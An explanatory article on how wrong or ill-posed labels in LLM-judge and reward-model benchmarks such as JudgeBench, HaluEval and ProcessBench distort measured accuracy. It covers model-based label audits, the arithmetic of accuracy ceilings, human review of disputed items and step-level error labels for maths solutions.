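### A reward model that agrees with bad labels

A model that often agrees with the wrong labels among those flagged may have learned the benchmark's mistakes, since a good judge should usually disagree with them.

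Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with a high score on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the judge benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, reward models showed no unusual agreement with bad labels.

They leave two explanations open. The first is accidental contamination. Skywork trained the model on 40 million response pairs from public preference datasets, and the judge benchmarks draw on some of the same sources, so the training data could have contained benchmark items or close variants of them, along with their labels. The second is over-optimisation. Once a benchmark is public, developers may generate training data that resembles it, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. The model can then learn the benchmark's quirks without training on its items.

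It isn't possible to tell the two apart from the responses alone, and Skywork hasn't released the training data for this generation of models. Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate, not as proof. They also note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling habits for other reasons. One possible reason is a preference for brevity. About three quarters of the reviewed items from judge benchmarks come from RM-Bench, and in many of its faulty chat pairs the chosen response is a single sentence that barely answers the question. A reward model that had learned not to favour long, elaborate responses would agree with those labels without having seen them.

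### Using models to check the labels for judges

The audit is circular. Judge benchmarks test whether models can tell good responses from bad ones, but the audit relies on that same ability to find label errors. It uses models' verdicts to flag suspicious labels, then uses another model to check whether those labels are wrong.

GPT-5.4 influences which items the audit flags, because it has the highest estimated ability in the panel, and it also supplies the classifications that determine the precision. To classify an item, it reads up to three arguments by strong models for the label and up to three against it. The 95% figure therefore shows that when strong models reject a label, another strong model usually finds their arguments convincing, which is weaker than showing that the label is wrong.

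Land and Bikel have several answers to this. They told GPT-5.4 to judge by the quality of the arguments on each side and not by its own preferences, though that instruction can't rule out a mistake it shares with the other strong models. They also present its classifications as a way to compare detection methods at scale, not as final corrections. And in their manual review, they found that GPT-5.4 tended to err in the benchmark's favour, accepting labels they would have called subjective. In one case, it upheld a label because it relied on other models' miscounts of palindromes. If that tendency is general, the true precision could be higher than reported.

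The manual review is the most convincing evidence, particularly where a person can confirm a defect without expert knowledge or a language model. In the multiple-choice version of MATH, all 16 items above the threshold had the same defect: two options gave the same answer in different notation, such as "20" and "20%".

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* tested a similar approach, using patterns in models' responses to select suspicious questions from nine benchmarks for expert review, with a precision of up to 84%. This figure isn't directly comparable with 95%, because the benchmarks and statistics were different and 84% is the best result rather than the average. But because experts reviewed the selected questions, the result supports the general idea that response patterns can locate bad ones.

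Both methods assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. If so, models that answer a sound item correctly should tend to have higher total scores, and an item that breaks this pattern is suspect, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in a post about *Fantastic Bugs*. But *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which items they do well on. If a group of otherwise weak models did well on an item, its curve would fall even if its label were correct.

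The audit's six reward models are an example of such a group. They all rank between 98th and 108th in overall ability, partly because they do badly on factual multiple-choice questions, but they do better on the judge benchmarks. When they correctly agree with a label there, the method counts this as agreement from weak models. Six models out of 114 can't shift a curve much, but a larger group could.

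Shared errors are a more serious problem because the likelihood calculation multiplies the models' probabilities together as if each model made its mistakes independently. But many models learn from similar text, and some learn from each other's output. Land and Bikel chose the panel so that no two models' records of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Some of that correlation arises simply because all models find the same items easy.

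If n models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the models carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Even with a modest assumed correlation of 0.3, the 114 models would be equivalent to only about three independent ones, and the likelihood ratio of 300 at the review threshold would greatly overstate the evidence.

GPQA Diamond offers a possible example of an error shared across models. The audit flagged 6 of its 165 questions, one of them among the 200 most suspicious items overall. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger models converged on the same option, which differed from the answer key. GPQA's writers designed their wrong options to attract people who know something about the subject but not enough, so either an effective wrong option or an incorrect key could make accuracy fall as models get stronger.

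If the six labels are correct, the method wrongly flagged 3.6% of the GPQA questions. By GPT-5.4's classifications, it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the correctly labelled items overall, so it seems to raise false alarms more often on very hard questions. But some of the six labels may be wrong, which would make the false-alarm rate on GPQA lower than 3.6%. For example, one of the six questions asks what to do before testing how a newly discovered molecule binds to its target, and reasonable experts could disagree about the answer.

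False alarms of this kind are harmful in a judge benchmark because the most useful pairs are those in which strong judges mistake the wrong response for the correct one. If the benchmark's maintainers deleted every flagged pair, they would remove some of these along with the bad labels, and the remaining benchmark would make judges look better than they are. They can avoid this by having a person solve each flagged question. The length of the hawk's curve can be calculated as 209.1 m, regardless of how many models give a different answer, but a disputed graduate-level chemistry question needs a chemist.

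## How wrong labels limit a judge's measured accuracy

Suppose a share ε of a benchmark's labels are flipped and the benchmark has no other faults. A perfect judge picks the better response in every pair, so it disagrees with every flipped label and scores 1 − ε. If 6% of the labels were flipped, it would score 94%.

A judge that makes mistakes also loses points to flipped labels, but it gains some as well. Call its true accuracy a, and assume that its mistakes are unrelated to the benchmark's. It agrees with the label in two situations:

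- The judge and the label are both right, with probability a(1 − ε).
- The judge and the label are both wrong, with probability (1 − a)ε. A pair has only two responses, so a wrong judge and a flipped label always point to the same one.

Its measured accuracy m is the sum of the two:

m = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

An extra point of true accuracy therefore adds only 1 − 2ε points of measured accuracy, so gaps between judges shrink by the same factor. The table shows the effect when 6% of the labels are flipped, which makes the factor 0.88.

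| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 95% | 89.6% | 55% |
| 90% | 85.2% | 36% |
| 70% | 67.6% | 13% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 6% |

The gap between the judges at 95% and 90% shrinks modestly, from 5 points to 4.4, but a benchmark would need roughly 30% more pairs to detect the smaller gap as reliably. The effect on error rates is larger. The judge with a true accuracy of 95% appears to be wrong on 10.4% of the pairs instead of 5%, and more than half of its apparent mistakes are correct verdicts.

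*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), a statistics paper, gives the same relation, solved for the true error rate. In terms of accuracy, it is a = (m − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With a known ε, one can use this formula to calculate a judge's true accuracy from its score, as long as the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the benchmark's labels.

### When a judge shares the benchmark's mistakes

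The formula fails if a judge tends to be wrong on the same pairs that are mislabeled. For example, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% might be wrong on every pair with a flipped label. Those pairs make up 6% of the benchmark, so the judge's other mistakes make up 4%. It disagrees with the label only on that 4% and scores 96%, two points more than a perfect judge. The formula would put its true accuracy at 102%.

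If a share ε of a benchmark's labels is wrong, a judge can score at most 1 − ε by agreeing with the correct labels. A judge with a higher score m must therefore also agree with at least a share (m − (1 − ε))/ε of the wrong labels. For example, if 6% of the labels are wrong, a judge that scores 96% must agree with at least one third of them. A judge with a lower score may also agree with wrong labels, since mistakes on correctly labeled items can bring its score down to 1 − ε or below.

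Flipped labels can also lower a judge's score. If the flipped labels are on easy questions, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% may answer all of those questions correctly and score only 84%. The same true accuracy can produce any score from 84% to 96%, depending on how many of the judge's mistakes fall on mislabeled questions.

A judge may agree with a benchmark's wrong labels because it makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key, or because it learned the labels in training. One Skywork reward model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. If such labels made up 6% of a benchmark, this difference would raise the model's measured accuracy by 2.4 points relative to its peers.

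### Pairs in which neither response is better

An ill-posed pair has no right answer, so a judge's score on it depends on how the judge behaves when it can't tell the responses apart. Under JudgeBench's two-order rule, which accepts one tie but not two, different habits earn very different scores:

| Behaviour on an ill-posed pair | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Declares a tie in both orders | 0% |
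| Always picks the response shown first | 0% |
| Guesses independently in each order | 25% |
| Declares a tie in one order and guesses in the other | 50% |
| Picks a response at random and keeps to it | 50% |
| Shares the answer key's mistake | 100% |

A judge that guesses scores higher than one that correctly declares a tie, and a judge that repeats an error in the answer key scores highest.

To include these pairs in the formula, let η (eta) be their share and g the judge's average score on them:

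m = (1 − ε − η)a + ε(1 − a) + ηg

Here a is the judge's accuracy on the pairs that have a better response. Suppose 6% of the pairs are ill-posed and no labels are flipped. A judge that is perfect on all the other pairs scores 94% if it declares ties, and about 97% if it has to choose and sticks to an arbitrary choice. If two judges have the same g, the gap between their measured accuracies is the gap in a multiplied by 1 − 2ε − η, so an ill-posed pair reduces the gap half as much as a flipped label does. But g can differ widely between judges, and ill-posed pairs can then create a gap in measured accuracy between judges with the same a.

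The two-order rule also slightly changes the effect of flipped labels. A judge gains the point on a flipped pair only if it prefers the worse response in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, it gets no point under either label. For a judge that is right on 90% of the pairs and inconsistent on half of the rest, 6% of flipped labels would lower the score to 84.9% instead of 85.2%.

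### The limit for JudgeBench

Land and Bikel flagged 21 of the 241 JudgeBench pairs to which they fitted a curve, or 8.7%. Assuming every flag marks a flipped label, a perfect judge would score about 91% if the other 109 pairs were equally faulty, and 94% if none of them had a bad label, since 21 of 350 is 6%. The flags may include false alarms, which would raise both scores, and the audit probably missed some bad labels, which would lower them.

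The best judges have already reached this range. When Li and colleagues showed each pair in a single order, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%. If the limit were 91.3%, each would have to agree with at least a fifth of the wrong labels to score that high. More likely, the 91.3% estimate is too low, because most of the flagged pairs that Land and Bikel describe are ill-posed. If all 21 flagged pairs were ill-posed, and a judge without a tie option matched the label on half of them, the limit would be about 96%.

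However, assuming an even split may overestimate strong judges' scores, because the flagged pairs are the ones whose labels strong models tend to reject. On a pair like the hawk question, a strong judge usually loses the whole point, as it would on a flipped label.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If the 350 pairs are treated as a random sample of the pairs that JudgeBench's pipeline could produce, a score of 93.1% is compatible with a long-run score between about 90% and 95%. For GPT-4o's 56.6% at release, the range is about 51% to 62%. The estimated share of flagged pairs, 21 out of 241, is compatible with a long-run share between about 6% and 13%.

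Collecting more pairs would reduce sampling error but not label error. A version of JudgeBench five times as large would narrow the margin of error around 93.1% from about 2.7 points to 1.2. If the new pairs came from the same sources and passed the same checks, the limit that wrong labels place on measured accuracy would stay the same.

### Scores by category

If label errors lower scores, judges should do worst in the categories with the most errors. Two strong judges show this pattern. Tan and colleagues report the scores for o3-mini at high reasoning effort, and Li and colleagues report those for GPT-6 Astra.

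| Category | Pairs flagged | o3-mini (high) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Reasoning | 5% | 89.8% | 95.9% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Knowledge | 14% | 67.5% | 90.9% |

GPT-6 Astra judged each pair in one order, while o3-mini judged each pair in both. Li and colleagues also count 67 mathematics and 143 knowledge pairs instead of the original 56 and 154, apparently because they moved the 11 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro into the mathematics category. Neither difference is likely to explain the pattern.

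But label errors can't explain most of o3-mini's low score on knowledge. Even if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 86% there, 18 points above o3-mini. GPT-6 Astra later reached 90.9% on nearly the same pairs with the same labels. So unless Astra agrees with many wrong labels, bad labels account for no more than about 9 of the 32 points that o3-mini lost.

A simpler explanation is that o3-mini is a small model that reasons well but knows relatively little. A judge can trace a program or work through a logic puzzle from the text alone, but it can't deduce a missing fact about virology. Other judges from the same period also had different strengths. GPT-4o did best on mathematics, with 75.0%, and scored 59.5% on coding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26.2%. These differences must come from the judges, since the labels were the same for all of them.

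o3-mini's perfect coding score shows how a judge can exceed the limit. The audit flagged one coding pair, coding.20, in which the rejected program crashed because the test machine lacked a library. To score 100%, o3-mini had to agree with that label too. There may have been a good reason to agree, such as the risk that the library would be unavailable, but a judge comparing only the algorithms would probably have been marked wrong on this pair. Each of the 42 coding pairs is worth 2.4 percentage points, and even a perfect score on so few pairs is compatible with a long-run score as low as 92%.

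### What people decided about the disputed pairs

Li and colleagues had people check many of the labels that strong judges reject. Their study compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities but no written explanation. They wanted to know whether the gap between the two on JudgeBench, where JEV scored 78.6%, was due to bad labels. The check had several steps:

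1. They took all 350 JudgeBench pairs, 400 pairs from RewardBench and 240 answers from HaluEval, a dataset that tests whether a judge can tell if an answer is supported by a given text.
2. They selected all 163 items on which JEV or GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, and added 20 on which both agreed with it, as controls.
3. A member of the research team judged all 183 items without seeing the labels, the judges' verdicts or the reason for each item's selection. A program had renamed the two responses in each pair and shuffled their order.
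4. For each pair, the annotator could pick either response or answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine". Li and colleagues count the last three answers as indecisive.

The annotator could use reference works, a calculator and code, but no language model. Li and colleagues had planned for a second person to repeat the work, but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. One of the paper's authors then settled the 39 items where the annotator and the model disagreed, so a person made every final decision. On JudgeBench, the annotator and the model agreed on 83.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.74. On RewardBench, kappa was only 0.29, so the decisions there are much less certain.

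JEV and GPT-6 Astra gave different verdicts on 69 JudgeBench pairs. People sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of these, with JEV on 1, and favored neither on the other 11. On another 15 pairs, both judges disagreed with the label. People sided with the label on 4 of these, with the judges on 1, and favored neither on the other 10, where they answered "both acceptable" on 6, "neither acceptable" on 2 and "cannot determine" on 2.

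The decisions can be regrouped to show what happened to each judge's apparent mistakes:

| | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the label | 75 | 24 |
| People agreed with the label | 60 | 5 |
| People agreed with the judge | 1 | 2 |
| People made no decisive choice | 14 | 17 |

People confirmed most of JEV's apparent mistakes but only 5 of GPT-6 Astra's 24. For 17 of the 24, they could not say which response was better. If their decisions are right, JudgeBench can measure almost no further improvement. A judge that corrected the five confirmed mistakes and otherwise gave the same verdicts as GPT-6 Astra would score 94.6%. To score higher, it would have to match labels that people considered wrong or couldn't confirm.

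The bad labels also slightly narrowed the gap between the two judges. GPT-6 Astra led by 14.6 points under the benchmark's labels. Its lead was 16.0 points when Li and colleagues counted only people's decisions on the pairs where the judges differed and gave neither judge credit for indecisive pairs. The formulas predict that bad labels narrow the gap, although here the narrowing came mostly from indecisive pairs and only one flipped label.

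The effect was larger on HaluEval, where each item is a single answer labelled as supported or hallucinated. JEV scored 87.5% on the 240 answers under the original labels, and GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7%. After Li and colleagues replaced the 28 labels that people had rejected, the scores rose to 95.8% and 98.3%. Both judges had disagreed with 24 of those 28 labels. In 23 of these cases, the original label was "hallucinated" although the text supported the answer.

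On the other four answers, JEV had agreed with the wrong label and GPT-6 Astra had not. Each correction took a point from JEV and gave one to GPT-6 Astra, so JEV went from two answers ahead to six behind. With so few answers involved, JEV's original lead was weak evidence that it was the better judge, and GPT-6 Astra was already ahead on the full set of 3,000 answers, by 88.4% to 87.3%. HaluEval's labels don't come from checked answers, so its error rate can't be used to estimate JudgeBench's, but the example shows that a judge can lead because it agrees with wrong labels.

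### How the human decisions compare with the flags

Neither check found many flipped labels in JudgeBench. People reversed only 2 of the 84 disputed labels, and Land and Bikel's examples include no clear case of a flipped label. Both checks suggest that the main problem is pairs in which neither response is clearly better. People gave 21 indecisive answers, and the audit happened to flag 21 pairs as well. Neither study reports how many pairs are on both lists.

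They also agree that the knowledge questions are the least reliable. Where JEV and GPT-6 Astra differed, 7 of the 22 decisions on knowledge pairs were indecisive, compared with 4 of the 47 in the other three categories. None of the nine decisions on coding pairs was indecisive.

In some respects, the human evidence is stronger. A person made each decision without knowing which response the models preferred, whereas GPT-5.4 classified the audit's flags after reading other models' arguments. Li and colleagues also covered all 350 pairs, while the audit left out 101. But the decisions rest mainly on one annotator, who judged questions from 14 academic disciplines without a specialist's help, so an indecisive answer may sometimes reflect the annotator's limited knowledge rather than a fault in the pair. Both the annotator and the person who settled the disagreements belonged to the research team.

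A more basic weakness of both checks is that they look for bad labels where models disagree with the label. If JEV and GPT-6 Astra both agree with a wrong label, the pair counts as a success for both, and a person reviews it only if it happens to be one of the controls. The same applies to ill-posed pairs, where two judges choosing at random would both match the label a quarter of the time.

JudgeBench had only seven controls. People agreed with the label on five and were indecisive on two. With so small a sample, the share of indecisive cases among the 266 pairs where both judges matched the label could be anywhere from 4% to 71%. A random sample of a hundred of those pairs would narrow this range considerably and show how often good scores depend on labels that people can't confirm.

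If the decisions on disputed pairs are correct, they show 2 flipped labels (0.6%) and 21 ill-posed pairs (6%) among the 350 pairs. A perfect judge would then score about 93% if it declared ties on the ill-posed pairs, or about 96% if it had to choose and matched half of their labels. Any bad labels that both judges agreed with would lower these limits.

### Do wrong labels change rankings?

If judges' mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, a better judge still gets a higher score on average, because the formula only narrows the gaps between scores. *Classification with imperfect training labels* reaches a similar conclusion about choosing a classifier's settings. The method doesn't need to change when labels are noisy, because the settings with the lowest measured error also have the lowest true error. Rankings can still change for other reasons, such as chance in a small sample or some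 judges agreeing with the wrong labels more often than others.

The best-known study of this question, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), concerns image recognition. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, and five crowd workers checked each one. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the average error rate was at least 3.3%.

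They then compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, using both the original and the corrected labels. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full test set, but almost reversed it on the 1,428 images whose original label was wrong and had a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last place to first.

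Part of this reversal is arithmetic, because a classifier gives one answer per image and so must miss the corrected label whenever it matches a wrong one. The corrections also began as predictions by a ResNet-50 network that crowd workers then confirmed, which may have favoured networks of the same family. More importantly, the larger networks matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned systematic errors in their training labels, or that developers had chosen their designs for scoring well on the faulty test.

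To see when this would affect the overall ranking, Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of mislabelled images by removing correctly labelled ones. At the original share of 2.9%, ResNet-50 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on the corrected labels. At about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the corrected labels, but the larger networks still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer who relied on those would have chosen the worse network.

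The share of flagged pairs in JudgeBench is close to 9%, but the ImageNet result doesn't carry over directly. ImageNet classifiers train on labels produced in the same way as the test labels, with the same kinds of error. Most judges never train on JudgeBench's labels, and in Land and Bikel's audit the stronger models were the ones that rejected the flagged labels. So bad labels in JudgeBench should usually lower strong judges' scores and bring them closer to those of weak judges. The judges' order would change only if the gap were already small or if a judge had learned the labels.

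Tan and colleagues tested six judges on an enlarged knowledge set, and the judges' ranking did not change. This result addresses sampling error more than label error, because the added pairs also took their answer keys from MMLU-Pro. If wrong keys in MMLU-Pro raise a particular judge's score relative to the others, they would do so in both versions of the set.

The result was close in places, even as a test of sampling error. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each lost about four points on the enlarged set, while the other four judges gained one to four points. Llama 3.1 70B was ahead of GPT-4o by one pair in the original set, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed ahead of Claude 3 Haiku by about 5 pairs out of 770 in the enlarged set.

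The best and worst of those six judges were 27 points apart on the original knowledge pairs, so label errors on a few per cent of the pairs could not have reversed their order. The gaps are much smaller among the leading judges of 2026. In Li and colleagues' single-order results, the top five range from 88.9% to 93.1%, a difference of 15 pairs, which is fewer than the 21 on which people could not say which response was better.

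## ProcessBench and expert labels for the first wrong step

An outcome label doesn't show where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians read solutions step by step and mark the first wrong step in each. The authors belong to the Qwen team at Alibaba, which also makes many of the models they tested. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions. A judge sees one problem and one solution at a time and must name the first wrong step or report that there is none.

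One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. In shortened form, a small Qwen model's solution runs:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. Therefore n = 28.

The experts marked step 3. Its identity has the wrong sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The model needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152.

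### From problems to labelled solutions

The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Llama and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, generated the solutions. For the two olympiad subsets, Zheng and colleagues left out the weaker models.

Some models start a new paragraph after every line of a solution, while others put a whole argument into one. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer had changed. The resulting solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the subset.

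Qwen2.5-72B also compared the final answers with the answer keys. The final dataset has 200 solutions with correct answers and 200 with incorrect answers for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three subsets.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a test and completed a tutorial. They still hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions and told them to check every step anyway. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth joined them, and then a fifth if needed, until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution.

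ProcessBench discarded about 30% of the solutions in all, including fewer than 1% in which the final answer didn't match the answer key but the experts found no error. Some of these probably had wrong keys, so this check removes a fault that JudgeBench's pipeline would have missed.

The table shows how easily the experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Subset | First three agreed, solutions with an error | First three agreed, solutions without an error | Needed five experts, solutions with an error |
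|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67% | 96% | 12% |
| MATH | 59% | 92% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% | 23% |
| Omni-MATH | 48% | 80% | 27% |

The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions kept in the benchmark. They agreed on none of the discarded solutions, so if those made up 30% of the total, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

### The score

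For each subset, Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which they call F1. (The name usually refers to the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

The conference version of the paper, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists both accuracies for every judge. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 28.2% of the flawed solutions and accepted 90.5% of the sound ones. Its score is

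2 × 28.2 × 90.5 / (28.2 + 90.5) ≈ 43.0

An ordinary average would be 59.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which suits this task because a judge can score well on one of them by default. A judge that accepted every solution would have an average of 50 but an F1 of 0. The overall score is the plain mean of the four subset scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions together count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

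### Correct answers with a wrong step

The experts found errors in many of the solutions with correct final answers, and the share of these false positives rises steeply with difficulty. The last column of the table, calculated from the same counts, gives the accuracy that a perfect judge of steps would score if the benchmark labelled each solution as sound or flawed from its final answer alone. Accuracy here is the share of labels matched, not F1.

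| Subset | Correct answers with a wrong step | Share | Accuracy of a perfect step-checker under outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 98% |
| MATH | 94 of 500 | 18.8% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 32.2% | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 | 51.8% | 74% |

Zheng and colleagues believe they were the first to show that false positives become more common on harder problems. The 2022 estimates for Minerva had already suggested this trend, but they were based on only 20 questions per difficulty level.

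If someone built response pairs from these Omni-MATH solutions, a judge that checked only for the correct answer could still score 100%. A judge that required every step to be valid would declare ties on about 52% of the pairs, so it could score at most 48% under JudgeBench's scoring rule.

JudgeBench has 56 mathematics pairs, from sources that range from school contests to an olympiad. At ProcessBench's rates for MATH and Omni-MATH, about 10 to 30 of the chosen responses would contain a wrong step. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o wrote JudgeBench's responses and JudgeBench filtered its questions.

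### How the choice of solutions affects the shares

The percentages apply to correct answers only. Half of ProcessBench's solutions have incorrect answers by design, so its overall share of flawed solutions (65%) doesn't show how often these models make mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues also spread the sample across models so that neither the weakest nor the strongest dominated. In ordinary use, strong models would supply more of the correct answers, which could lower the share of false positives. The effect may be small, because Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher rate than the others. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), also from the Qwen team, had people check a separate sample of correct answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Errors again became more common from GSM8K to Omni-MATH.

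The discarded solutions add uncertainty. Suppose the team discarded 30% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, the same share it discarded overall. The experts would then have read about 714 of them and failed to agree on 214. The share of false positives would be 36% if all 214 were sound and 66% if all were flawed. The true figure is probably in the upper half of this range, since experts had more trouble agreeing on flawed solutions.

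Another possible distortion comes from the model that checked the final answers. If Qwen2.5-72B marked a wrong answer as correct, the experts would find the error behind it, and the solution would count as a false positive. Language models make this mistake, and answers to olympiad problems can be hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) seems to contradict the MATH figure. It describes mismatches between a solution's answer and its reasoning as extremely rare on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, for every model it tested. Its explanation is that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right answer when so many answers are possible. That doesn't fit the experts' findings on Omni-MATH, where the answers are no easier to guess. The two results may differ because the models were different, or because Gemini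 2.5 Pro checked each solution by comparing it with a reference solution, which could miss a small error that an expert reading line by line would mark.

### Scores at release and since

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of judge. Process reward models score each step, and the first step with a score below some threshold counts as the predicted error. The others were general-purpose language models prompted to go through the solution and name the first wrong paragraph. The table gives some of the F1 scores from 2024.

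| Judge | Kind | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted model | 82.9 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
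| o1-mini | Prompted model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Reasoning models did best, probably because they could work through the problem before answering. Zheng and colleagues call QwQ-32B-Preview, Qwen's own reasoning model, competitive with GPT-4o. But QwQ's score in the table comes from a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o's comes from one. With a single attempt that always took the most likely next token, QwQ averaged 49.1, well below GPT-4o. Reasoning models can do badly when run this way, so 49.1 may be too low, but the table's comparison still favors QwQ.

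A month later, Zhang and colleagues reported 73.5 and 78.3 for two new process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B. In July 2025, *RefCritic* (2025) reported an average of 77 for a model that writes long critiques. The Qwen models were still a standard comparison in September 2026, when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM performed best overall among the process reward models it compared, although the paper's own method did better on MATH.

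None of these scores beats o1-mini's 87.9 from 2024. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because these later papers mainly test small models trained for the task. The strongest general models of 2026 would probably score higher, since such models have improved so much on JudgeBench.

Small differences between papers' results mean little, because researchers convert a reward model's scores into a predicted step in different ways. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K subset, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose the one that worked best on the MATH subset. Both subsets are part of ProcessBench, so both thresholds were tuned on test data. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found that every method it tried did better when only the text of the current step was scored, rather than everything up to that point.

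Most judges have more trouble finding errors than recognising sound solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, and its prompted judge became worse at finding errors as the problems got harder.

### Do judges trained on final answers miss these errors?

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers derive step labels from final answers. In Math-Shepherd, a model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the correct answer. But a model can reach the correct answer from a wrong step, as it does in every false positive, so this method tends to label such steps as valid.

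Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on the 521 false positives in ProcessBench. Two of their models can be compared closely because both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and the other on PRM800K, a set of human step labels for solutions to MATH problems. The table shows how often each found the first wrong step. The figures for solutions with incorrect answers are Zhang and colleagues' totals minus the false positives.

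| Subset | Labels from final answers: incorrect answer | Labels from final answers: correct answer | Human labels: incorrect answer | Human labels: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 10% | 48% | 50% |
| OlympiadBench | 8% | 4% | 37% | 32% |
| Omni-MATH | 5% | 1% | 31% | 28% |

The model trained on labels from final answers missed most errors whether the final answer was correct or not, but it did especially badly when the answer was correct, finding 19 of 521 errors across all four subsets. The model trained on human labels found 174 of them, and it did almost as well with correct answers as with incorrect ones. It was also trained on fewer examples, about 264,000 compared with 440,000. The datasets differ in other ways, such as which models wrote the solutions, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap.

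Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in another experiment. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by the final-answer method and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B to check each step. The reward model trained on the final-answer labels averaged 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on Qwen2.5-72B's labels averaged 46.5. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that step labels estimated from final answers match human labels poorly, even with a more capable model or more attempts per step.

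Tests based on final answers would hide this weakness. Researchers often evaluate a reward model by having it pick one of eight solutions and checking whether the answer is correct. On this test, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which gives a whole response one score, averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 69.3%. On ProcessBench they scored 38.9 and 78.3. The ProcessBench comparison is a little unfair to the first model, which had to score partial solutions, but picking correct answers clearly requires much less than finding the first mistake.

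Training without step labels doesn't always have this result. *RefCritic* reached its average of 77 without them. Its training rewarded critiques that helped improve a solution, and the critiques grew from about 3,000 to 8,000 tokens during training. Rewarding useful corrections encourages the model to find the actual mistake, which rewarding it for predicting the final answer doesn't.

### What counts as an error

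Zheng and colleagues gave the annotators four examples of errors to look for: mathematical errors such as wrong calculations, invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. The list was not meant to be complete, and annotators could rely on their own expertise.

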